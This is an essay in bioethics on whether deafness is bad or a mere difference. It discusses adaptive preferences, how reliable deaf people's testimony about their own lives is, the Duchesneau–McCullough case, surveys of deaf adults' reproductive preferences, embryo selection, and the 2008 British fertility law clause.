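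Proksch and Bavelier (2002) measured attention through behavior rather than brain scans, which can't show that someone sees better. They asked people to search for a shape while ignoring a distracting one. The more the distractor slowed someone down, the more attention they had left over for the place where it appeared. Deaf people had more attention to spare in the periphery than hearing people, and less in the center. Hearing people who had signed from birth didn't show this pattern, so it seems to come from deafness rather than signing.

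This difference in peripheral attention is real, and it could help someone cycling in traffic or watching several children. But it is as much a shift of attention as a gain, since less goes to the center of vision. It also does not fully replace hearing, which warns people of things behind them or in the next room.

Many other goods that people attribute to deafness come from signing. Cooper cites reports that babies who see signing from birth can sign "milk" at four months, when other babies can only cry. But a hearing baby with signing parents can do the same, so this is a reason to teach every baby to sign. Sign poetry and theater are also open to hearing children of deaf adults. Kahane and Savulescu are largely right about these goods, although a hearing adult who takes evening classes won't acquire what a Deaf child gets from growing up with sign language.

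Membership is harder to classify. Deaf people often describe their clubs as a family or a village, and hearing signers may never belong in quite the same way. Cooper replies that many people hate village life, where everyone knows your business and it is easy to become an outcast. Silence is another possible benefit of deafness. Someone who lives between a railway and a school might be glad not to hear either, though hearing people can also block out noise with earplugs.

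Deafness seems to involve somewhat more loss than gain, even where deaf people are treated fairly. Whether it makes a particular life worse depends on what the person cares about. Cooper concludes that being deaf may be bad for some people who were born deaf and not for others, partly because some badly want to talk with hearing people and others are content among signers. This is more plausible than either general view. A Deaf sculptor with a signing family may lose nothing she would miss. A sociable deaf man who is the only signer in his town loses a great deal, partly because his neighbors don't sign and partly because he can't hear.

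### Why not deafen a hearing baby?

The most uncomfortable objection to the mere-difference view is about causing disability. Barnes considers a mother, Cara, who values disability and has good reason to think that any child she raises will be happy. Cara puts her six-month-old daughter, Daisy, through a painless procedure that disables her for life. If the procedure made Daisy deaf, nearly everyone would think Cara had acted wrongly, but it isn't obvious why if deafness is a mere difference.

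Barnes says that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't. If a man carelessly deafens a colleague, she may have to learn a new language and find other work, and she may lose touch with friends. But Daisy has no job and hasn't learned to talk, so the transition to being deaf would do her little harm.

In Daisy's case, Barnes relies on a principle of non-interference, under which nobody should drastically alter a child's physical development without a good reason. This answer is better than it may sound, because most people would also condemn a mother who had her healthy baby girl turned into a boy because she wanted more boys in the world, without having to think it worse to be male.

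The principle is problematic because it applies in both directions. Andrić and Wündisch compare Cara's case with its reverse, in which Daisy is born disabled and Cara has her treated so that she grows up without the disability. Most people think Cara does something good in the reverse case. Barnes holds that Cara acts wrongly in both cases if she has no justification beyond the disability itself.

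Barnes adds that the two acts needn't be equally wrong, because deafening a child exposes her to prejudice, while treatment moves her into a comfortable majority. Andrić and Wündisch think any appeal to the greater risks of disability leads to a dilemma. If the risks come from injustice, they should disappear in a just society, which is where the mere-difference view must be tested. If they would remain, disability seems bad for people after all.

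Kahane and Savulescu also ask about cases in which nobody interferes. Suppose a virus is about to leave a hearing baby deaf but otherwise healthy, and a harmless medicine would stop it. Parents who withheld the medicine would seem to do wrong, yet a rule against interfering gives them no reason to use it. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* similarly concludes in its abstract that neither transition costs nor non-interference can account for every case. Barnes answers that her view allows people to treat a virus differently from a genetic condition, and that much depends on whether failing to prevent something is as bad as causing it. She could say that the medicine keeps the baby's life on its existing course. But a simpler explanation is that the baby would otherwise lose something worth having, and most parents would probably give that reason.

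In most real families, though, there is a reason not to deafen a baby even if deafness isn't bad in itself. Her parents speak and don't sign, so she would lose easy access to a language. The same reason can justify an implant for a deaf baby with hearing parents, since Barnes objects only to unjustified interference. People's horror at Cara is therefore weak evidence that deafness would be worse in a fair society, because they may be imagining Daisy in today's society.

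A fairer test would put Cara in Chilmark, where everyone signs. Deafening Daisy there still seems wrong, and the principle of non-interference can explain why. The principle has more trouble explaining why giving a deaf baby hearing in Chilmark seems harmless or even kind. Barnes would suspect that this reaction reflects a hearing person's bias, and she may be partly right. But Daisy would also lose the sound of the fiddle and the surf, and someone can count those as losses without looking down on people who never had them. Parents who selected a deaf embryo would not be taking such things away from a hearing child.

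## Can deaf people's contentment with deafness be taken at face value?

Barnes's case for mere difference depends heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. A Deaf writer quoted on Gallaudet University's website gives testimony of this kind. The writer grew up with deaf parents, went to deaf schools, and doesn't feel disabled. The writer says of being deaf, "It is who I am," and would choose to stay deaf.

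Many hearing people would be unmoved by this and would point out that people adjust their wishes to what they can have. A deaf person usually can't have ordinary hearing, and continuing to want it would be painful. The writer would therefore probably claim to be content even if hearing would have been better, so the claim is weak evidence that it wouldn't have been. Philosophers call a preference shaped by restricted options an adaptive preference.

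The argument challenges the preference to remain deaf. It is much weaker against the preference to sign, because many signers had already spent years in oral schools.

### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter he first published in 1983, he begins with La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who can't reach the ripe grapes high on a trellis and declares them too green. Elster was criticizing utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't get them.

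Giving up on grapes you can't reach isn't foolish. Begon (2015) explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that, on the usual accounts, the problem with the preference of the fox in Aesop's fable is how he formed it. He changed his mind without noticing why, and his new opinion doesn't fit his own taste in fruit. If he had deliberately learned to like a sweeter fruit lower down, he wouldn't have been fooling himself.

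Deaf people could resemble either fox. A teenager is like La Fontaine's fox if she longs for an implant, learns that her auditory nerve is too damaged for one, and then decides that hearing people only ever hear noise. A man is like the fox who learns to like other fruit if he knows he will never hear music and devotes himself to sign poetry instead.

Most people born deaf don't fit the fable well, because they never heard and so had nothing to give up. *Adaptation and illness severity* points out that people adapt to new circumstances, and for someone born deaf, deafness isn't new. Elster's definition also covers preferences that limited options shaped from the start, so the critic can still use it. But then it applies to nearly everyone, since most people's tastes in food, music and company depend heavily on what was around when they were small.

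### Nussbaum's list and Khader's test

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Elster was wrong to focus on how a preference forms. A child who dreams of being the world's best opera singer usually drops the idea without noticing, and nobody distrusts the adult's later choice of career. In a passage Begon quotes, Nussbaum says that a change of preference is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what they should not. This requires a list of what people should want, and hers consists of "central capabilities", meaning real opportunities to do things that a flourishing life requires, such as being well nourished and forming attachments to others.

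The economist Amartya Sen's example of widows in India shows why such a list is useful. In 1944, after the Bengal famine, 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers. The widows were in worse health but had learned to expect less. A government that allocated medical care according to people's satisfaction with their own health would have given priority to the widowers.

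Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach treats disabled people like the widows. If the list includes the use of the senses, a deaf life is deficient by definition, and any deaf person who likes it has an adaptive preference. Begon replies that using one's senses needn't mean using all five. In her view, what deaf people often lack is education, work and a part in public life, all of which a society could provide. But she also thinks Nussbaum's method is circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to agree on the list, yet Nussbaum counts preferences as reliable only if the people who hold them already value what is on it.

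Begon proposes asking separately whether a preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person and whether it is a poor guide to what others owe them. The word "adaptive" conflates these questions. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may know exactly what she wants, but she is still entitled to food. Similarly, a deaf man who has never had an interpreter may sensibly have stopped minding, but his hospital can't treat that as a reason not to book one.

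Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, is more cautious about calling a preference adaptive. She worries that if people define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, they will stop listening to the deprived, and she warns against mistaking a different culture's idea of a good life for resignation. She also assumes that people generally want to flourish. Under the test she proposed in 2011, a person's preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and they would probably give it up in better conditions.

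Khader's test is harder for a critic of Deaf contentment to meet than Nussbaum's. The critic has to show that someone with a language, friends and an education is failing to flourish in some basic way, and it isn't enough to say that hearing is good and the writer at Gallaudet lacks it. The critic also has to predict a change of mind that may never happen.

### Does the critic argue in a circle?

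Barnes mainly replies that critics use the label only where they already think a condition is bad. A gay man who says he is happy being gay might also be making the best of something he can't change, but few people today would explain his happiness that way. Critics treat the deaf man differently because they think deafness is worse than hearing, which is the point in dispute. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes calls dismissing disabled people's testimony in this way a "testimonial injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people's word too little credit out of prejudice.

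Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, thinks Barnes overstates this reply. A critic who has other grounds for thinking deafness a disadvantage, such as the loss of music and warning sounds, can reasonably use adaptation to explain why many deaf people disagree. She doesn't have to say the same about gay people, because she doesn't think being gay is a disadvantage.

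Marsh is right that such a critic may keep her opinion, but only the critic's other grounds support it. Adaptation can explain why deaf people would be content even if deafness were bad, but it gives no reason to think that deafness is bad.

Marsh also points out that most people are optimistic about their own lives and get used to misfortunes quickly. If these ordinary psychological processes can hide from deaf people how badly their lives are going, they are also at work in the critic. To be consistent, a critic who doubts deaf people's happiness on these grounds must also doubt her own.

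A deaf person can still be wrong about some aspects of deafness. Marsh imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says that she values being deaf, which she is in a far better position to know than a stranger who pictures her life as a nightmare. If she adds that she would have been no happier if she could hear, her experience supports that claim much less, because she has never heard. Marsh compares this to his own belief that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota. He feels confident about it but admits that he probably doesn't know.

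Barnes herself doesn't take all the testimony literally. Kazez (2016) points out that people who celebrate their disabilities are calling them good, whereas Barnes concludes only that they are neutral. Other disabled people are unhappy with their disabilities. Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who says that her disorder is not good, whatever wisdom and love have come from it. Anyone who relies on testimony has to decide how to combine these conflicting reports.

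### Hearing people haven't tried it either

Hearing people who dread deafness also know only one side. Marsh thinks Deaf people may fairly doubt a hearing man who says he would have been less happy born deaf. The writer at Gallaudet learned from family and friends that being deaf is a way of life. Hearing families likewise teach their children to value hearing, usually without mentioning it.

Unlike a deaf person who can't become hearing, a hearing man could make himself deaf if he wanted to, so he isn't dismissing something he can't have. But he has never been deaf, and when he imagines it, he probably imagines losing his hearing and half his friends next week rather than never having heard.

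The gap between outsiders' guesses and disabled people's own reports is well documented, and Barnes also appeals to it. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes the 1999 study that named this the "disability paradox", in which Albrecht and Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with a range of disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent.

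One explanation for why hearing people doubt deaf people's contentment is the focusing illusion. Someone asked to imagine being deaf thinks about missing jokes and the radio, and forgets that breakfast, her children and the garden would be much the same. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a review of what brain-injured patients can still do, adds that healthy people underestimate how far disabled people adapt.

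Another explanation is that the two groups use the rating scale differently. A woman who calls her life "7 out of 10" may be comparing herself with people her own age, or with others who share her condition. If so, she and a healthy person could give the same number to very different lives. The brain-injury review acknowledges that this happens but cites research suggesting it can't be the main reason for the gap.

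Scales can also hide an improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* discusses patients recovering from surgery who expected their quality of life to improve but reported no improvement. They may have felt no better, or they may have raised their standards as they recovered. Healthy people's ratings have a similar problem. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey and colleagues found that people's own health affects how sharply they distinguish milder conditions from more severe ones.

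One way around this difficulty is the "time trade-off", in which a researcher asks how many years of life someone would give up to live the rest without the condition. A year is the same length for everyone, so the answer depends less on what each person means by "good". *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) used this method with people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. They valued life with a colostomy much more highly than a sample of the public did, so at least some of the gap between the two groups seems to be real.

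Adaptation doesn't make someone's happiness false, either. A deaf woman who learns to sign, fits a flashing doorbell and finds friends she can talk to has adapted, and her life is better for it. People can also adapt by denying that anything is wrong, which would be a reason to distrust what they say. But researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of adaptation with a questionnaire about happiness.

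These studies concern disabilities in general, or conditions that people mostly acquire as adults. They show that a hearing person's guess about deaf life is probably too gloomy, but not that someone born deaf would have been no happier with hearing.

### Paul on gaining a sense

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks outsiders judge badly for a deeper reason. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which discusses cochlear implants, describes experiences that change what a person cares about and also teach her what the experience is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and another is gaining or losing a sense.

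*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reduces the first part of her argument to two premises. You can know what an experience is like only if you have had it, and you can estimate its value to you only if you know what it is like. So a woman who has always been deaf can't estimate what hearing would be worth to her as an experience, nor can a hearing woman do so for deafness. Reading about the experience won't help much. In one thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows all the physics of color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She still seems to learn something when she first sees red.

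Critics reply that people can often use a similar experience to imagine one they haven't had. Someone who has raised a much younger brother has some idea of what being a parent is like. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* acknowledges, this reply is least convincing for a new sense, because nothing in a deaf person's life is much like hearing a voice.

A deaf woman of forty could instead ask people who have gained hearing. Suppose nine in ten implant users say they are glad they had the surgery. The philosopher Sarah Moss's work on probability suggests why the woman can't conclude that she has a 90% chance of being glad too. She would first need to know that she isn't an exception, and she probably is an exception if most of those users had surgery as babies or went deaf late in life.

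The second part of Paul's argument is about changing preferences. The deaf woman may care about the Deaf club now but care more about the radio after years of being able to hear. If she would be glad of whichever life she ended up with, her gladness afterward can't show that she chose well. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that she weigh the preferences of her past, present and future selves, much as a government weighs those of different citizens. Paul objects that this treats her future self as a stranger.

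Parents deciding whether a baby should get a cochlear implant face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person who grew up with an implant can't judge what growing up in the Deaf community would have been worth to her, and vice versa.

That goes too far if it means nobody can compare the two lives. A deaf woman can find out whether people like her usually manage phone calls after surgery, and whether her employer would promote her if she could manage them. She doesn't need to know what a voice sounds like to care about either. Paul's argument is strongest for goods that consist in the experience itself, such as music, and these are also the goods hearing people tend to mention first.

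### People who have lived both ways

Some people have experience of both conditions, and it would be natural to let them decide. Their reports don't all point the same way.

Josh Swiller, who received an implant as an adult, told the Taipei Times (2008) that his first week with it was a real disappointment because all he heard was nonsense. Then one day he passed a stranger talking on a phone and understood every word without trying, which had never happened to him before. *‘Transforming’ self and world* (Finlay and Molano-Fisher, 2008) describes Patricia Molano-Fisher's implant as "a mixed blessing". After 50 years of profound deafness, she found the noise overwhelming, and both she and other people seemed different to her. Brandon Edquist, a graphic designer, explained on the podcast Twenty Thousand Hertz why he has an implant but chooses not to use it.

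People can want to hear more without rejecting deafness. Victoria Manning, a New Zealander deaf since she was four, felt at home in the Deaf community and at Gallaudet. In *Best of Story Collider* (2025), she describes deciding to have an implant while fearing that she would lose her identity as a deaf person.

Selection affects all these reports. Adults who ask for an implant mostly wanted more hearing to begin with, and those who stop using one may have had poor results. Even Swiller can compare deafness only with hearing through an implant, not with ordinary hearing. People who go deaf late in life do know ordinary hearing, but few of them have lived among signers. Their reports also depend on more than how much they can hear. Hayhoe, in *When Gucci make hearing aids, I'll be deaf*, argues that he is less impaired now than he was before doctors diagnosed his hearing loss. Hardly anyone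 has been both fully hearing and a fluent member of a Deaf community, though some of the older people who receive gene therapy may come closer.

The order of the two experiences matters too. Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed. These former patients had lived both ways, yet they valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the 567 members of the public did. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives. They might also have had their colostomies for less time than current patients, and so never got used to them. On either explanation, a person who gains hearing could look back on her deaf years as worse than she found them at the time. Researchers could reduce this problem by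 questioning the same people before surgery and again several years later.

### Signs of a damaging adaptation

Some deaf people's contentment may still be like the fox's. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues for separating the states that the term "adaptive preference" covers, such as beliefs and values. Beliefs are easier to check. If a deaf man doesn't want to hear because he thinks hearing people find everyday noise unbearable, someone can correct him. If he then wants to hear, his preference was like the fox's.

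People who can't admit to missing anything may also be fooling themselves. Marsh describes a deaf person who grants that she can't hear beautiful music or the voices of people she loves, but says that feeling music and belonging to the Deaf community are equally good. She may be wrong about that, but it would be hard to accuse her of fooling herself, because she acknowledges the value of what she is missing.

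The timing of a change in attitude can also suggest its cause. If a woman longed to hear until a surgeon turned her down, and began to sneer at hearing the following week, disappointment is the most likely reason. But her scorn may fade into ordinary acceptance of her deafness, and there is no reason to distrust that.

The conditions in which someone formed the preference probably matter most. A man who had little language until his teens, has never met a Deaf adult, and has no job might say he is fine. His contentment is worrying in the way the widows' was. If he learned to sign well and found work and friends, he would probably be shocked at what he used to put up with. He might still have no wish to hear, in which case he had adapted to isolation rather than to deafness.

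The writer at Gallaudet had a signing family, a school and a community from the start. The writer once strongly opposed implants and has gradually changed their view of them for young children, but would still choose to stay deaf. Under Khader's test, a critic who calls the preference to stay deaf adaptive has to show that the writer would give it up in better conditions, and it is hard to say what those conditions would be.

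## Do deaf parents choose to have deaf children, and is it wrong if they do?

A Deaf woman who would choose to stay deaf might still hope for a hearing baby, or have no preference. Surveys suggest that only a minority of deaf people would prefer a deaf child, and there is hardly any evidence of parents using embryo tests to have one. Still, philosophers and lawmakers have argued about choosing deaf children for more than twenty years, largely because of one American family.

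### Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough

In March 2002 the *Washington Post* published an article about Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a Deaf couple in Maryland who had set out to have deaf children. Dorfman (2024) retells the story in *Selecting for Disability*. The two women ran a mental health practice for Washington's large Deaf community. They first asked a sperm bank for a deaf donor, but it refused because congenital deafness disqualifies donors. They then asked a friend with five generations of deafness in his family, and he donated twice. Their daughter, Jehanne, and their son, Gauvin, born five years later, are both deaf.

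The couple did not use in vitro fertilization (IVF) or a genetic test, so they could only improve their chances of having a deaf child. They then had to wait about two months after each birth to find out whether the baby could hear. They took a good deal of trouble to have a deaf child, but before Gauvin's hearing test they said that a hearing baby would be a blessing and a deaf baby "a special blessing".

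They thought they would be better parents to a deaf child because they would understand the child's feelings and communicate more easily. They also pointed out that Black people have harder lives, yet parents may pick a Black donor if they want to share a culture with their child. They called the decision personal and said they weren't making a political statement.

The reaction was often hostile. In the *Nature* feature *Deaf by design*, Dennis (2004) mentions a piece on the Fox News website headlined "Victims from birth". Jehanne later studied at Gallaudet and graduated from the University of Virginia's law school. Her success is a good answer to anyone who expected her life to be miserable, though it can't show how a hearing child of the same parents would have done.

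### What deaf adults say they want

Many more deaf people wish for a deaf child than are willing to act on that wish. In *Attitudes of Deaf Adults toward Genetic Testing for Hereditary Deafness*, Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (1998) surveyed 87 deaf people at the 1997 "Deaf Nation" conference in England, and 13 (15%) said they would prefer to have deaf children. An earlier American survey found the same preference in 14 of 74 deaf and hard of hearing college students.

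Delegates at a conference on Deaf culture probably want deaf children more than most deaf people do. They also filled in the questionnaire surrounded by other delegates, after a talk on how deaf people could educate the hearing world. When critics objected, the researchers answered in *Reply to Michie and Marteau* (1999) that they had deliberately chosen a culturally biased sample because they were interested in cultural attitudes.

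Middleton, Hewison and Mueller's next survey, reported in *Prenatal Diagnosis for Inherited Deafness* (2001), was much broader. It reached 1,314 people across Britain through hospitals, schools, charities and magazines, and asked whether they would consider a test for deafness during pregnancy and what they would do with the result.

| | Deaf people | Hard of hearing or deafened people | Hearing people with a deaf parent or child |
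|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 644 | 143 | 527 |
| Would consider a test | 21% | 39% | 49% |
| Of these, preferred hearing children | 36% | 61% | 69% |
| Of these, would consider abortion if the fetus was deaf | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Of these, would consider abortion if the fetus was hearing | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 132 deaf people who were interested in a test, 73 didn't mind whether their child was deaf, 48 preferred a hearing child and 11 preferred a deaf one. Nine of those 11 were culturally Deaf. Members of the Deaf community were less likely than other deaf people to want a test, so these numbers may understate how many would like a deaf child. Most of those who wanted a test planned to use it to prepare, for example by thinking about which language the child would need.

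The 2% who would consider aborting a hearing fetus attracted the most attention. In their abstract, Middleton and colleagues describe them as 2% of deaf participants, but they were three of the 132 who wanted a test, or about one in 200 of all the deaf people surveyed. The question was also hypothetical, and the researchers suspect that someone who gives this answer might in reality be content with a hearing child.

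Other surveys fit this pattern. In *Whose Deaf Genes Are They Anyway?*, Emery, Middleton and Turner (2010) report that only 6% in their latest research preferred a deaf baby. They also cite several surveys in which some deaf adults expressed this preference, including a 2002 survey by Stern and colleagues. In *Deaf Community and Genetics*, Middleton, Emery and colleagues (2013) cite the same 2002 survey as evidence that Deaf people expect genetic testing to do more harm than good. Opinion of testing may have softened since. *Attitudes of deaf individuals towards genetic testing of genes*, based on a survey that recruited partly at a 2015 conference in Alabama, reports more positive attitudes than in 1998.

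A few people have gone beyond having a preference. In *Views, Knowledge, and Beliefs about Genetics and Genetic Counseling among Deaf People*, Middleton, Emery and Turner (2010) quote a Deaf man who was close to deciding whether to conceive a child with a Deaf friend through assisted reproduction. He didn't say whether he hoped the child would be deaf. Another Deaf man was excited that genetics might "create more deaf people", while a deaf man who used speech hoped it would eradicate deafness.

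Choosing a partner is a simpler way to affect a child's chances of being deaf. Taneja, Pandya and colleagues (2004) surveyed deaf college students in *Attitudes of deaf individuals towards genetic testing*. According to Dennis, more than half of the 64 who replied were interested in considering genetic test results when they chose a partner, but the question didn't show whether they wanted a deaf child or a hearing one. Most said they wouldn't choose a partner in order to have either.

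### Four American clinics

Embryo selection gives parents more control than choosing a donor. In IVF, doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory. A few days later, they can take a cell from each embryo, test its genes and transfer only an embryo the parents want.

Susannah Baruch and her colleagues asked 415 American fertility clinics how they used genetic tests on embryos, and received 186 valid responses (*Genetic testing of embryos*, 2008). According to The Washington Times (2006), of the 137 clinics that had tested embryos, four (3%) said they had done so for families who wanted a child with a disability.

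The survey didn't establish that any deaf child had been born this way, because the researchers didn't ask about births. The question covered disability in general, so the families might have wanted a child with dwarfism. The researchers had also promised the clinics anonymity, which made the answers hard to check. Seven major programs told reporters that nobody had ever asked them for this. Mark Hughes, whose Detroit laboratory tested embryos for many clinics, called the finding "total nonsense" and said it couldn't be true because his laboratory worked with them all.

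Later writers have often misreported the 3%. Emery and colleagues describe it as a share of the people who used embryo testing, when it was a share of clinics. Three percent of all users would be many families, while the four clinics behind the figure might have had one such family each. Dorfman cites a different 3% from the same survey, the share of test cycles that parents used to avoid diseases linked to the X chromosome.

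Dorfman concludes that there is no good evidence that parents are selecting embryos for disability, and traces the whole debate to the *Washington Post* story, which didn't involve an embryo test. He is probably right that the practice is very rare, but parents who did it would have good reason to keep quiet. Carol Padden, a deaf linguist, told Dennis that admitting to an interest in such a test is "very risky". Even ASRM, the professional body for American fertility doctors, had to rely on anecdotes when it reported in *Transferring embryos with genetic anomalies detected in preimplantation testing* (2018) that most patients seem not to use embryos with a serious genetic anomaly.

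Genetics is another reason to expect few cases. If both partners have GJB2 deafness, all their children will be deaf anyway. If the partners are deaf because of recessive variants in different genes, each child normally inherits a working copy of both genes and can hear, so there is no deaf embryo to choose. Dennis describes one such couple, whom she calls John and Karen. They desperately wanted a deaf baby, and it took them two years to get over their disappointment and start trying for a child. An embryo test is useful only to couples who could have either a deaf or a hearing child, and few of them are likely to go through IVF just to have a deaf one.

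Hearing couples are much more likely to use such tests, to avoid having a deaf baby. In 2002, a Melbourne clinic tested embryos for one such couple. Many health workers also support telling couples before pregnancy how likely they are to have a deaf child. *Views of healthcare professionals on the inclusion of genes* reports that 55% of those surveyed wanted carrier screening for prospective parents to include deafness genes, and 12% were opposed.

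### The British clause of 2008

In 2007 the British government introduced a bill to update its fertility law. One clause barred clinics from preferring embryos or donors with a genetic abnormality to those not known to have one. It applied to abnormalities that carry a significant risk of "a serious physical or mental disability" or another serious medical condition.

The clause doesn't force anyone to have a test, and a couple whose embryos all carry the abnormality may still use one of them. But if deafness counts as serious, a couple with one deaf and one hearing embryo may not choose the deaf one, and a British clinic could not help a couple like Duchesneau and McCullough choose a deaf donor over a hearing one.

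The bill didn't mention deafness, but its supporters had it in mind. Baroness Deech, a former head of the fertility regulator, told the House of Lords that the clause would prevent parents from deliberately choosing an embryo likely to be deaf, and said she hoped her colleagues would be pleased. The government's explanatory notes referred to people abroad who had selected deaf donors to have a deaf child, almost certainly the couple in Maryland.

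Three days after Deech's speech, a blog called Grumpy Old Deafies alerted its readers. Campaigners set up a website called Stop Eugenics, with material in British Sign Language and English, and marched through London to Downing Street. Emery argued their case on BBC radio, so he wrote about the campaign as a participant. After the campaigners met officials from the Department of Health, the government removed the reference to deaf donors from the notes. It kept the clause, which became law in November 2008. The clause does not define "serious", so it remains unclear whether the ban covers deafness.

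Newspapers mostly reported that Deaf people were demanding the right to deaf babies. Emery and colleagues say the campaigners were more concerned that the law treated deaf embryos as abnormal and required couples who had their embryos tested to choose a hearing one if available. The campaigners also complained that nobody had seriously tried to consult Deaf people. Dorfman adds that Parliament was legislating against a problem nobody had shown to exist.

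The clause also left parents free to reject a deaf embryo. The regulator in the Australian state of Victoria also permitted tests to avoid deafness but not to select for it. Wasserman and Asch argue that doctors willing to select a hearing child should be willing to select a deaf one. Their argument is a strong reply to people who think parents should decide for themselves. It doesn't work against someone who thinks hearing benefits the child, because that person has a reason to treat the two requests differently.

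Geneticists also disagree about this. A survey asked 2,906 of them in 36 countries whether they would test a fetus for a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child. None in Norway and 1% in France said they would, compared with 9% in Britain and about 35% in the United States.

### Is the wish a mistake?

Some critics of Duchesneau and McCullough might think the couple's wish for a deaf child was a mistake. Others might accept that the couple truly valued having a deaf child but think they shouldn't have acted on it, and these critics have to show that the act was wrong. If neither objection succeeds, the couple acted permissibly, however strange their choice seems to hearing people.

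The couple's wish depended partly on a belief about parenting, which could be false. Sparrow, who defends such choices, thinks some Deaf parents could reasonably believe they are "capable of being much better parents" to a child who fully belongs to their culture. One reply is that a hearing baby with Deaf parents also learns to sign from birth. The bioethicist Silvia Camporesi argues that Deaf parents don't have to shut a child out of the hearing world to include her in their own. Levy took a similar view soon after the *Washington Post* article, though he thought the couple deserved compassion rather than condemnation. Ted Supalla, a deaf researcher quoted by Dennis, has hearing children who sign with him and speak to their hearing mother.

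But Deaf parents will find part of their hearing child's life hard to follow. They may not be able to talk to her best friend, or to the friend's parents at the door. Gary Kerridge, who lost his hearing as a child, told Dennis that Deaf people always see even hearing people from Deaf families as somewhat different.

CODAs know from experience what it is like to be that hearing child. In an anonymous online survey of 66 CODAs, 72.3% had no preference for deaf or hearing children of their own, and 45.5% regarded deafness as a distinct culture rather than a disability. Sixty percent thought parents shouldn't have access to reproductive technology to select either for or against deafness. CODAs who answer a survey on this subject may feel closer to the Deaf community than other CODAs do. Still, if being the hearing child in a Deaf family were usually a misfortune, more of them would presumably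 want deaf children.

A Deaf couple would therefore be mistaken if they wanted a deaf child because they thought a hearing one would be lost to them. But they might also want a child who shares their whole way of life, and that wish needn't depend on a false belief. The philosopher Jacqueline Mae Wallis defends selecting for deafness in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* She points out that Deaf parents usually know CODAs and have seen how such families turn out, and some still prefer a deaf child. Since these parents know what the alternative is like, their preference is probably not just a mistake.

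### Does selection harm the child?

During the debate on the British clause, Earl Howe called the idea of selecting for disability "repellent" because it ignored the future welfare of the child. But it is hard to say which child is worse off.

Suppose a couple has two embryos. One would become Ana, who can hear, and the other would become Beth, who is deaf. They choose Beth. She may later wish that she could hear, but if her parents had chosen the other embryo, Ana would exist and Beth wouldn't. As long as Beth's life is worth living, the choice hasn't made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and usually credit it to Derek Parfit. It applies to the 2002 case too, because a hearing donor would have fathered a different child rather than a hearing Gauvin.

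Matti Häyry, a Finnish philosopher, uses this difference to argue that selecting a deaf embryo isn't like deafening a hearing baby, because the baby would lose her hearing while Beth loses nothing. Kirsten Rabe Smolensky, an American law professor, drew a similar line when she proposed that children should be able to sue parents who alter an embryo's genes to cause a disability, but not parents who only select an embryo.

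Häyry also asks why, if life is good, anyone would deprive some potential people of it because of their personal qualities. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks it would be better if no deaf children were born. But it doesn't help the couple choose, because Ana misses out on life if they pick Beth.

Non-identity is a good answer to Earl Howe, but it excuses too much. The philosopher Joseph Stramondo says it sets "an incredibly low bar". Suppose a couple had a healthy embryo but knowingly chose one whose life would be full of pain and only just worth living. They wouldn't have made that child worse off, yet most people would think they had acted badly. If most people are right, parents can choose wrongly without harming the child they have, and a critic can argue that parents who select for deafness choose wrongly in this way.

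### The child with the best expected life

Savulescu makes an argument of this kind. Under his principle of "procreative beneficence", parents who can choose between possible children have a significant reason to have the one with the best expected life. The principle compares Beth's life with Ana's, so it applies even though Beth has lost nothing. He doesn't conclude that the law should force parents to follow it, and he has defended couples' freedom to select a deaf child.

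Savulescu and Kahane argue that whether there is a reason against selecting deafness depends on how well a deaf child would fare compared with the other possible children. Unlike most deaf children, Beth has parents who sign, so she is unlikely to suffer language deprivation, and she will grow up knowing Deaf adults. But Ana would have had these advantages too, and could also have heard music and talked easily with people who don't sign. If everything else were equal, Ana would probably have had a slightly better expected life.

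Everything else may not be equal. If Beth's parents are right that they would understand her better than they would understand Ana, that could easily matter more to a child than music does. An outsider would struggle to judge this for a particular family, and the parents may be too hopeful. The principle therefore gives most Deaf couples some reason to choose the hearing embryo, but often not a strong one.

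Wasserman and Asch deny that parents have even this reason. They don't think people should be trying to improve the world when they decide which child to have. This seems too permissive in the case of the embryo that would have a painful life. Most of us would expect the parents to care which child they had, even though neither exists yet.

The philosopher Melissa Seymour Fahmy asks how much suffering or lost opportunity parents must expect before they have a duty to have a different child or no child at all. Two people with GJB2 deafness can have only deaf children together. If it is wrong to have Beth when one could have had Ana, it might seem wrong for them to have a child together when they could have used a hearing donor. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Savulescu could reply that by using a donor they would give up having a child who is biologically theirs, while a couple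 choosing between two embryos gives up much less. But if the couple with the embryos have always hoped for a deaf child, they may give up a good deal by choosing Ana.

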